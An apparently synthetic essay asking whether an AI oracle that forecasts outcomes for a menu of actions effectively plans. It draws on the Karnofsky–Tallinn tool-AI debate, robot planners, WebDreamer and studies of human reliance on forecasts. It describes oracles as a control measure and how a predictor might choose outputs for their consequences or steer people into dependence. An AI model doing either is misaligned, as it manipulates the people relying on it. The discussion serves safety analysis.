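# Does answering conditional questions about a menu of actions amount to planning?

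## Conditional questions, menus and the choice that follows

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It cannot send an email or move a robot arm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles as one way to control a system much more intelligent than its makers, and found that even this limited role raises considerable problems. An agent, by contrast, observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals.

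A planner works out what to do before anyone does it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes Scientist AI, a question-answering AI without goals, describes planning as reasoning to predict which sequence of actions will work best. A chess program that searches through moves and replies plans explicitly in this sense, while a neural network that proposes its move instantly plans only implicitly, through behaviour it learned in training.

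On this description, a large part of planning is prediction, which is what an oracle is for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, makes the related point that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. Suppose people ask an oracle what would happen under each action on a list, and take the action with the best forecast. The oracle's answers determine what they do, although it recommended nothing. Whether this kind of answering amounts to planning matters because much of an oracle's appeal is that it is not a system that plans and acts.

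An oracle's predictor is the part that assigns probabilities to outcomes. A conditional question has the form "if we did A, how likely is outcome O?" In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) define a conditional forecast as a set of forecasts, one for each value the condition can take. They give the example of the United Nations climate panel, which predicts average global temperatures under various air pollution scenarios.

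Conditional questions are useful, and they can sometimes be answered correctly when any single forecast would be wrong. Boeken and colleagues show this with a stylised epidemic in which policy-makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. If a forecaster announces a high chance, distancing follows and cases stay few. If the forecaster announces a low chance, nobody distances and cases multiply. Both forecasts are therefore wrong, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it. The policy-makers read both conditional forecasts and pick the better branch, and the prediction holds. The forecast keeps all of its influence over events, but now through the policy-makers' choice between the branches.

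### A city, a river and eight schemes

A city wants protection from floods, and its engineers have drawn up eight schemes. About each one, the city asks an oracle, "If we built this scheme, how likely is it that we would avoid major flood damage for ten years?" These are the true probabilities.

| Scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding major damage | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

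The menu is the list of eight candidate actions. The outcome measure, which the questions ask about and the city uses to rank the schemes, is avoiding major damage for ten years. The choice rule is how the city uses the forecasts to decide what to build. This city uses the simplest one, the max rule, and builds the scheme with the best forecast. Each forecast is about the effect of choosing the scheme, which *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes as P(Y | do(X)), rather than how often places that have such a scheme avoid major damage.

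If the oracle's forecasts match the truth, the city builds Scheme 1 and has a 62% chance of ten years without major damage. If it picked one of the eight schemes at random instead, its chance would be about 47%, the average of the row. Acting on the answers therefore raises the city's chance by about fifteen percentage points.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, sets out the same arrangement formally. A decision-maker faces a finite set of actions and a finite set of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. The predictor supplies a probability for every outcome under every action. A decision rule *D* then takes the whole table of forecasts, *p*, and returns one action. For a city that cares only about avoiding damage, the max rule comes down to

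$$D(p) = \arg\max_a \; p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the forecast chance of avoiding damage under scheme $a$. The table is the only thing that goes into the rule. Once the city has fixed the menu, the outcome measure and a way of breaking ties, nothing except the forecasts can alter which scheme it builds.

The city will also build only one scheme, so the other seven forecasts will never be tested. As Lee and colleagues point out, only one history takes place. They get around this by asking about a computer strategy game. They copy a saved game, make one change, such as switching a civilisation's form of government or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game run on, so that each branch has an outcome to score against. A city can't be copied and rerun this way. Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational correctness, which concerns actions that might still follow once the forecast is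 out, from counterfactual correctness, which concerns actions that the forecast has itself ruled out. Under the max rule, seven of the city's eight forecasts are counterfactual, because the table itself rules out those schemes. Even the forecast for Scheme 1 is only weakly tested, since a serious flood in year six is compatible with 0.62.

### Reporting the facts and settling the choice

One natural view is that the oracle did not plan the city's flood defences. It estimated eight probabilities, which were already fixed before anyone asked about them. The engineers drew up the menu, and the city picked the outcome measure and signed the contract. A hydrologist who handed over the same table would hardly count as the author of the city's policy.

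Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a view like this with the example of Google Maps, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it changes a setting and looks at another. Nothing in the software gains when the driver obeys, so it has no reason to trick anybody, and Karnofsky sketched a general program for "tool" AIs on the same pattern. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, added a practical argument: a rule that an advanced AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying it. (Byrnes noted in 2022 that the post no longer reflects his thinking.)

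Those who disagree point to what people do with the answers on the screen. One reader replied to Byrnes that humans who are technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. Gwern replied to the Google Maps example that people ask for directions in order to drive. Many drivers follow the routes, which shifts traffic patterns, and if the software gives each driver the route best for that driver alone, traffic can get worse for everybody.

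The answers determine the action more closely in the city than on the roads, because the max rule leaves the city no choice once it has the figures. If the oracle had printed 0.58 for Scheme 1 instead of 0.62, the city would have built Scheme 2. The figure alone had the same effect as a recommendation. A facts-only rule admits questions with a determinate true answer and refuses requests for advice or plans, so it would have allowed all eight questions.

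Both reactions rest on something true. The oracle only reported facts, and its report settled the choice.

### Three questions that people run together

The disagreement is partly about which system the word "planning" applies to and partly about safety, and people switch between the two without noticing.

**Does the composite plan?** The composite is the system formed by the predictor and the user's choice rule. The predictor estimates how likely each action on a menu is to succeed, and the rule picks the action with the highest estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes a similar point about its own proposal, the goal-free Scientist AI. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers with outside software, and feeding the results back in. The city does much less, since it asks only once,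 about whole schemes its engineers have already designed, and feeds nothing back. It is debatable how much of the planning this leaves to the composite and how much the engineers had finished before anyone consulted the predictor.

Whether the predictor plans depends on how it produces its numbers. One predictor might reach 0.62 by modelling rainfall, river levels and the strength of the walls. Another might work out which table would lead the city to build a scheme whose outcome is easy to predict, and output that table. Both could produce the same eight figures on a given day, so nobody at city hall could tell the predictors apart by reading them. Only the second has chosen its output for its consequences. Hudson lists several ways this second kind of predictor could arise. For instance, a model might learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. The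 composite can plan with either kind of predictor inside it, so the fact that the composite plans doesn't show that the predictor does.

Planning alone does not determine whether either of them is dangerous. A chess program, for example, plans but is harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that an AI system must have three properties together to pose the dangers of lost control the paper describes: affordances (the range of things it can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Removing any one of them should remove most of that risk.

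But loss of control is not the only danger. Suppose that Scheme 1 keeps the city dry by sending the water into villages downstream. Nobody asked about the villages, so the forecast is still 0.62 and the city builds the scheme. Gwern reports that Stuart Armstrong warned of this sort of omission, where the summary of a suggestion leaves out a downside that people would have cared about. The predictor can be honest and have no harmful aims. The harm comes from an outcome measure that was too narrow and a rule that selected schemes by that measure alone. A composite with a better outcome measure might plan just as effectively without doing harm.

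### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

None of this would matter much in practice if AI forecasts were poor, and until recently skilled people made better ones. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in *Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy* that humans were still ahead in February 2026. It projected that AI systems would pass its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professionals by the middle of 2027.

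The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

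Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the claim of parity. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that the benchmark's questions are unlike those that decision-makers bring. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients. The institute acknowledges that the baseline is old and plans a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. The Metaculus Cup is also limited, because its questions cover only the next four months and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Neither contest tests anything close to a forecast of ten years of floods.

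Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, while the city wants to know what would happen if it built something. AI systems seem to be weaker on conditional questions like this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year before the post and found significantly worse results than on ordinary questions. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

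The most direct evidence on "what happens if we do A" comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the registered plans of studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the size of the effects. She compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' cut-off dates. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers (a standard deviation is the usual spread of the outcome in the population studied). Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well, giving wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

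That is good enough to inform a real decision, though most effects in such trials are modest. The test also did not ask the models to rank rival options on one menu, and the city needs a ranking. Scheme 1 leads Scheme 2 by two percentage points and Scheme 3 by three, so an error that would be acceptable in a forecasting contest could change which scheme the city builds.

Low prices may do as much as accuracy to spread the practice. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Few cities would pay the human price for eight separate forecasts, but a menu of eight hundred would be affordable at the machine price. Astral Codex Ten notes that FutureSearch and two competitors, Preseen and Mantic, already sell conditional forecasts as an explicit feature.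 Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the same article, its co-founder Toby Shevlane says the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future before assigning probabilities to the answers. A city that used such a system could also let it write the menu, and would then supply only the outcome measure and the choice rule.

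## How a table of forecasts becomes a plan

The program that Karnofsky sketched for "tool" AIs follows nearly the same steps as the city did when it chose its flood scheme. He wrote it in May 2011, while discussing AI risk by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn suspected that even an AI built only to answer questions would have goals hidden inside it. In their published correspondence (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky replied with the code and asked Tallinn which part would worry him.

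### Karnofsky's program, line by line

In plain words, the program runs like this:

```
measure = work out what the user wants
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = measure(outcome)
    if score > best score so far:
        remember this action and its score
report the remembered action
```

The first line turns the user's request into an outcome measure, which gives every possible outcome a number. Karnofsky asked only that this line interpret the request as well as a person would.

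The program then goes through a fixed list of possible actions and predicts the outcome of each, using a fixed body of data that Karnofsky imagined as larger than any human could process. He thought only the prediction step had to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011. Tallinn picked the same step when he answered the question a week later.

The next line scores each forecast. The city hardly needs it, because its oracle already gives the chance of the result the city wants, and that chance is the score. The program then compares the scores. Scheme 1 comes first with 0.62, and no later scheme scores higher. If the engineers had listed the schemes in reverse order, the program would have found a new leader at every step and still finished with Scheme 1. When two actions tie, the program keeps the one listed first, because only a strictly higher score replaces the leader.

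The last line reports the winning action. Karnofsky wanted a display, like the one in Google Maps, that would break the action into parts and show what to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

Five days earlier, Karnofsky had sent Tallinn an even simpler program, two lines long, that predicts the outcome of one hypothetical action and prints the prediction. The city's oracle is this program, run eight times. It doesn't list actions, score them or pick the best one. Tallinn answered that anyone could add those steps with a trivial "master" program that queries the oracle repeatedly. His example was a program that keeps querying it for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn later pressed him on whether such a loop would be trivial to add, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure how much the result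 could achieve, since a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person.

### The same loop in a robot

Robotics researchers control machines with a very similar program. They first train a model to predict what state the machine will be in after an action. In the version that *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) describes, the controller generates a batch of random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the sequence with the highest total reward:

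$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H-1} r(\hat{s}_{t'}, a_{t'})$$

Here $A$ is one sequence of actions from the batch, $a_{t'}$ is its action at step $t'$, $\hat{s}_{t'}$ is the state the model predicts for that step, $r$ is the reward, and $H$ is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The controller carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then checks where the machine actually is and starts again.

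This is about as simple as a planner gets, which is why *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it. The predictive model is the only part that learns, so the machine's performance depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Under a standard textbook definition, reproduced in course slides from McGill University (2026), planning is any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. By this definition, the predictive model is an input to planning, and the loop around it, which the city carries out by hand, is the planning.

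| Step | Karnofsky's program | Robot planner | City with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as a good outcome | Program, from the user's request | Designers, who write the reward function | City |
| List the actions | Fixed in advance | Random generator | City's engineers |
| Predict each outcome | Program | Learned model | Oracle |
| Score the outcomes and keep the best | Program | Program | City |
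| Last step | Program reports the action | Program carries out the first action | City builds the scheme |

If a contractor's computer ran the whole loop and sent out the diggers itself, using the same menu, forecasts and outcome measure, it would also build Scheme 1. Finding the largest of eight numbers gives the same result whether a computer or a clerk at city hall does it.

The equivalence holds only if the forecasts are the same in both cases, and they might not be. If councillors tend to cut the budget halfway through and the contractor's computer doesn't, the true chances of success differ, and a different scheme may rank first.

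A year after the emails, Karnofsky wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a "tool" and an "agent" both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought, though without great confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before performing any of them. If so, programmers can leave out the instruction to act. This is a reasonable argument that people could build such tools. But everything that makes the plan effective is in the calculation that tool and agent share, so any extra safety has to come from what the user does between reading the report and acting on it.

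Karnofsky relied on that interval. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, had answered him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), and in the comments below it Karnofsky described how he would use a very capable planning program. The program would print its plan in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effects, but would have no means of carrying it out. Users would adjust what the program was maximising until the plan looked safe and desirable, and only then carry it out with other tools. A city that follows the max rule builds straight from the table, without any of these steps.

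Yudkowsky doubted that the printing and explaining would be simple. To describe a plan's effects, a program must identify the ones people care about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music may omit the loss. Anyone can read the 0.62 in the city's table, but the oracle avoids most of this difficulty only because the table covers nothing except flood damage.

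The actions also need describing. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, points out that the best plan for a large goal will probably be a string of small steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, rather than a single clear proposal, so whoever judges it will depend on a summary. The city's engineers know what Scheme 1 is because they designed it, but if the oracle had also written the menu, the city would be choosing among summaries.

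### A billion sequences or eighty questions

Yudkowsky's technical objection was to the second line of the program, which goes through every possible action. Google Maps does not check every possible route. He wrote that someone designing it would start with a method such as A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance still to go. If that were too slow, the designer could use a faster variant that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. The route then depends partly on the search method, so two programs with the same road data and the same criterion for a good route could send a driver different ways.

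Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. Computers could already work out exactly where any series of turns would leave the cube, but by his account it still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

The numbers grow quickly once a plan has several steps. Say the city does its flood works in ten yearly stages and has eight options at each. The number of possible ten-year programmes is

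$$8^{10} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824.$$

Asking about all of them would take 34 years at one question per second, and would cost billions of dollars at a few dollars per machine forecast. *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) gives the general formula, $K^T$ sequences for $K$ options over $T$ steps. Its robot can consider every sequence because it chooses from a small library of movements.

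Most planners evaluate only a sample of the possible plans. A thousand of the city's programmes, drawn at random, would be about a millionth of the total, but the best of them would on average beat 99.9% of all the programmes. Random sampling will find a good programme if many different ones work fairly well, but it will almost certainly fail if success depends on getting ten particular steps right in order, however good the forecasts are.

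Researchers therefore put work into choosing the candidates. The driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares only fifteen sequences before each decision. Fifteen are enough because its designers chose sensible ones, such as driving straight, braking, or turning left for ten steps and then driving straight for five. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) replaces the random method with one that generates smoother sequences and shifts them towards those with high predicted rewards, because a robot hand needs coordination and precision.

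Yudkowsky's objection therefore limits what the comparison with a robot planner shows about the city. Engineers had already discarded many schemes before eight reached the council, so the eight forecasts settled only the last stage of a much longer search. The objection is weaker when there are few options to begin with, as in a vote on three tax rates, and stronger when someone asks a machine for "the best way to protect the city", because the machine then has to do the searching as well.

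The city appears able to avoid asking about all billion sequences. It can ask about this year's eight options, take the best, wait a year, and ask about the next eight. Over ten years, short factual answers to 80 questions would determine which of the billion sequences it follows. The city never asks about the programmes it has already ruled out, and each year it can take into account what has actually happened.

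### What today's forecast assumes about later steps

But an answer about this year's step depends on what the city does in later years. Suppose that this year the city can either raise its old river wall or buy land for a reservoir. Raising the wall gives a 55% chance of avoiding major damage, whatever the city does afterwards. Buying the land gives an 80% chance if the city builds the reservoir next year, but only 30% if it doesn't, because the land alone offers no protection.

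How good is buying the land? If the city usually finishes only one such project in four, the answer is

$$0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.425,$$

and the max rule raises the wall. But suppose the city intends to consult the oracle again next year and take the better option. It will then see 0.80 for building the reservoir and 0.30 for leaving the land empty, and it will build. On that assumption the chance is 0.80, and the max rule buys the land. The question "If we buy the land, how likely are we to avoid major damage?" has two defensible answers, and they lead to different decisions.

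Assuming that old habits will continue is safe in one respect. The study notes *Dynamic programming* (2019) summarise a textbook result called the policy improvement theorem. Suppose someone always picks the best next step on the assumption that every later step will follow the old policy. If the predictions are right, that person will do at least as well overall as the old policy would have done, but may still fall well short of the best plan. The city that assumes its own bad habits will continue raises the wall and settles for 55%, although it could have reached 80%.

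The figure of 0.425 may also not hold if the city now consults the oracle every year, because it was a forecast for a city that didn't. After buying the land, the city would have come back the next year, read the new table and built the reservoir. To answer accurately, the oracle has to predict its own answer next year and how the city will respond to it.

Over ten years, each year's forecast depends on what the city will choose the next year, which depends on the forecasts it will see then, and those depend on the year after. The standard way to calculate this is to start from the final year and work backwards. Different programmes often lead to the same situation, which saves work because the calculation from that point on needs doing only once. But if the city asks only 80 questions, instead of asking about each of the billion sequences, the oracle has to find the good continuations itself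 to work out each answer.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the broader claim that any sufficiently intelligent tool will contain search processes and planners of its own. One specific reason to expect this is that some forecasts have to account for good later choices, which a predictor could find by searching. But a trained predictor might instead have learned from experience which first steps tend to turn out well, without searching at all. Whether either method would make the predictor an agent is a separate question.

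The city can remove the ambiguity by putting the assumption into the question. It could ask what would happen if it bought the land and then built nothing, carried on as usual, or took the oracle's top-rated option every year. Each question has its own true answer, and a facts-only rule would allow all three. The third question makes the oracle's future influence part of the fact it reports.

Armstrong argues that if plans go better when a very capable AI oversees them, plans that bring people back to consult it will get higher ratings. In the city's case, an option that works only with careful yearly adjustment would get a higher rating on the assumption that the oracle will be there to help, while a plain wall would not. Even a perfectly honest oracle could therefore favour options that leave the city dependent on it. Armstrong is reasoning about a superintelligent system and has no experiment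 to support the argument, but its conclusion follows whenever good advice later raises an option's true chance of success.

Robot planners deal with later steps more crudely. They fix a whole sequence of actions, forecast its results, carry out the beginning and then plan again. In its designers' example, the driving agent plans fifteen steps and performs four before replanning, so its forecast assumes eleven further steps that it may well never take. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) describes a method that replans after every action, which stops errors in the model from building up. A city can do the same only if its first step leaves its options open. It can change its mind more easily after buying land than after building a dam.

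### Language models that predict before they click

Karnofsky told Tallinn that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooked it up as the car's "master", which he called neither easy nor tempting. Researchers have since hooked language models up to web browsers this way. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a system that carries out tasks on websites. Before each click, a language model proposes several actions, drops those that look irrelevant, and describes in words how the page would change after each of the rest. GPT-4o then rates each imagined result several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the ratings. A single line of ordinary code picks the action with the highest average, and the browser carries it out.

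In one illustration, the candidate actions are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the system does it. The system has the same structure as Karnofsky's program, except that it executes the highest-scoring action instead of reporting it. The language models also write the menu and apply the outcome measure, so the user supplies only the task.

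The researchers wanted forecasts because it is hard to experiment on the web. Tree search, an alternative method, tries actions and goes back when they fail. That works on a test site that the researchers can reset. On a real shop's website, nobody can count on undoing an order, so the system has to predict the result of a click instead of trying it.

The experiments compared WebDreamer with a "reactive" agent that chooses each action directly, without forecasts. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and Reddit. Online-Mind2Web, with 100 tasks, and Mind2Web-Live, with 104, use real websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed.

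| System | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as predictor | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-72B as predictor | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as predictor | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as predictor | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o making the predictions, WebDreamer beat the reactive agent on all three sets, but the gains were modest. It completed about 14 more tasks on the first set, 11 more on the second and 5 more on the third. The second set also relies on an automatic marker that agrees with human judges only 85% of the time. Tree search did slightly better where it was possible, but it took about 786 seconds on average for a shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the reactive agent.

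The lower rows show how much performance depends on the predictor. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, the system did no better than the reactive agent on two of the three sets. Gu and colleagues then trained the same model on 3.1 million examples of what happens after an action on a web page. With the resulting model, Dreamer-7B, the system came close to its results with GPT-4o on all three sets. The system chose better actions even though this training taught the model only to describe the next state of a page, not to choose an action.

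Gu and colleagues tested whether a second look at the candidates could explain the gain without forecasts. On the shopping tasks, they removed the prediction step and asked the rating model to judge each candidate directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. Performance dropped too when they kept the forecasts but stopped the model from removing irrelevant candidates first, so the quality of the menu also mattered.

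WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. At two or three steps it still beat the reactive agent, but by less. To look further, the model had to imagine what the system would do next, and it tended to invent helpful actions that the predicted page did not offer. Every first step then seemed to lead to a good outcome, so the forecasts no longer separated the candidates. As in the city's reservoir problem, the forecasts assumed later steps that nobody could take. Even a one-step forecast depends on an assumption about later steps, because calling a page "on track" presupposes that something competent will finish the job from there. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and stronger predictors may be able to look further ahead and still separate the candidates.

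## How often people act on the best-looking forecast

The code that chooses WebDreamer's clicks always takes the top-rated action. The city does the same, but only because the example gives it the max rule. Real officials, patients and managers can read a forecast and then do something else. The more often they do, the less the answers narrow down which action people take, and the fewer bits of selection they provide (a measure of that narrowing in powers of two).

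Most research on this question has studied machines that recommend a single action, rather than tables of forecasts. How often people follow the recommendation varies greatly.

### Personal advice from a chatbot

One of the higher rates comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people said they had followed its advice.

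In a control group that talked to the same model about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, and nobody checked what the participants actually did. Some of the headline figure may therefore reflect how easy the suggestions were to follow, or how readily people say they took one.

The stakes made little difference to how often people reported following advice. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to grade how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advised actions were, and people reported following the advice in more than 60% of the cases with high or very high stakes. They were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which matters because advice to do what someone already intended doesn't change what they do. However, the link with surprise is only a correlation, and most of the conversations were about fairly everyday problems.

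### Judges who see a risk score

Officials are less consistent. In New York City, a scoring tool estimates how likely each arrested person is to return to court, and the judge, prosecution and defence all receive the result before the first hearing. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. "Simple release" in the table means release without bail or supervision.

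| Charge | Tool recommended simple release | Judges granted it when the tool recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

The tool's forecasts were good. When it recommended simple release and judges let the person out before trial, 90% attended every court date. Judges still went against its recommendations in most violent felony cases.

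Individual judges also differ widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that 15% of judges followed a tool's release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

Even these figures don't measure how much influence the tools had. Goh and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the judges looked at the recommendations. A judge who would have released an accused shoplifter anyway counts as having followed the tool's recommendation to release.

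Judges can evidently agree with a tool most of the time even when it changes their decisions very little. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool that many American courts use. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the same tool in which giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

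*Man and machine* also cites a laboratory study that came closer to measuring influence, in which participants changed their own predictions in just 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Likewise, if the city's engineers already favoured Scheme 1 and would have built it without a forecast, the forecast of 0.62 did not affect the decision, even though the city built the top-ranked scheme.

### A forecast without a recommendation

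The city's oracle gives forecasts but no recommendations, so the most relevant evidence would separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of a recommendation. Kentucky came close to doing this by accident. When judges there set bail, a court officer describes the case over the phone. Early in 2011, the officer could mention whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court as low, moderate or high. That June, a new law kept the checklist and added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

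*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. The checklist rated 90% of cases low or moderate risk, but before the law judges released defendants without money bail only about a third of the time. After the law, the rate of release without money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. High-risk cases showed no similar rise.

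The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. After the adjustment, the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off, even though the forecasts had not changed.

Albright argues that the recommendations changed judges' decisions by reducing the blame they would face for a mistake. Judges already had the risk levels, so a recommendation that only passed on information should have changed nothing. But if someone is rearrested after being released, the judge can point to the recommendation. Even with that protection, judges required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

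Kentucky's forecast left more open than the city's does, so the Kentucky case may not show that a bare table of forecasts has much less influence than advice. A judge can't tell from "moderate risk" whether to release someone. The legislature had to choose a cut-off, and it chose 14 points on the checklist's scale of 0 to 24. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

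People don't need a cut-off to compare the schemes in the city's table. Anyone who cares only about avoiding flood damage can see that 0.62 is better than 0.60, so people might treat the top line much like a recommendation. They might equally decide that a difference of two percentage points is too small to matter, and build the scheme they already liked.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how often people act on the best-looking forecast. The studies of chatbot users gave them advice, and the studies of judges gave them a risk score for one person, but none gave a forecast for every option on a menu. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment that gives the same menu to three randomly assigned groups. One group would see no forecasts, one would see forecasts, and one would see forecasts and a recommendation to take the option with the best forecast. The difference between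 the first two groups would show how much the forecasts alone change people's choices.

### Markets that make the decision

Some organisations act on the forecast automatically, so that no one can ignore it. They use futarchy, a system of government by prediction market that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the early 2000s. Hanson explains the basic idea in *Futarchy Details*. An organisation chooses an outcome measure that it can check later. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if the organisation adopts a proposal and, in a separate market, on what it will be if the organisation doesn't. The organisation adopts the proposal if the first estimate is higher, and cancels all bets on the option it didn't take. For example, a company could decide whether to fire its chief executive by comparing the share prices that the two markets predict.

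Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe such systems as a set of conditional markets joined to a decision rule. This can be the max rule, although they note that it can reward traders for misreporting their beliefs. A futarchy therefore has the same structure as the city's arrangement, except that traders replace the oracle and a binding rule replaces the council's habit.

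MetaDAO is a working example of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared funds through software on a blockchain. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, it puts every major decision to a market, from launching a product to destroying 99% of its treasury. The outcome measure is the price of its own token, which works roughly like a share.

Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains how prices determine whether a proposal passes. For each proposal, the software opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market. Traders who deposit money receive tokens for both and can trade in either. Someone who expects the proposal to make the organisation more valuable buys in the pass market, which raises its price. When trading closes, usually after five days, the software averages each market's price over the whole period, so a brief jump has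 little effect.

In Blockworks' example, the pass price must be at least 3% higher than the fail price. If the pass price averages $10.40 and the fail price averages $10.00, the gap is 4%, so the proposal passes and the software carries it out. If the pass price had averaged $10.20, the proposal would have failed, even though traders still expected it to do some good. This rule is more cautious than the max rule because a proposal has to beat the status quo by a set margin.

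In an early count, Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reported 15 proposals and said the project had fought off several adversarial attempts. The article is openly enthusiastic about MetaDAO, and 15 decisions are too few to show that the system can withstand a determined attacker.

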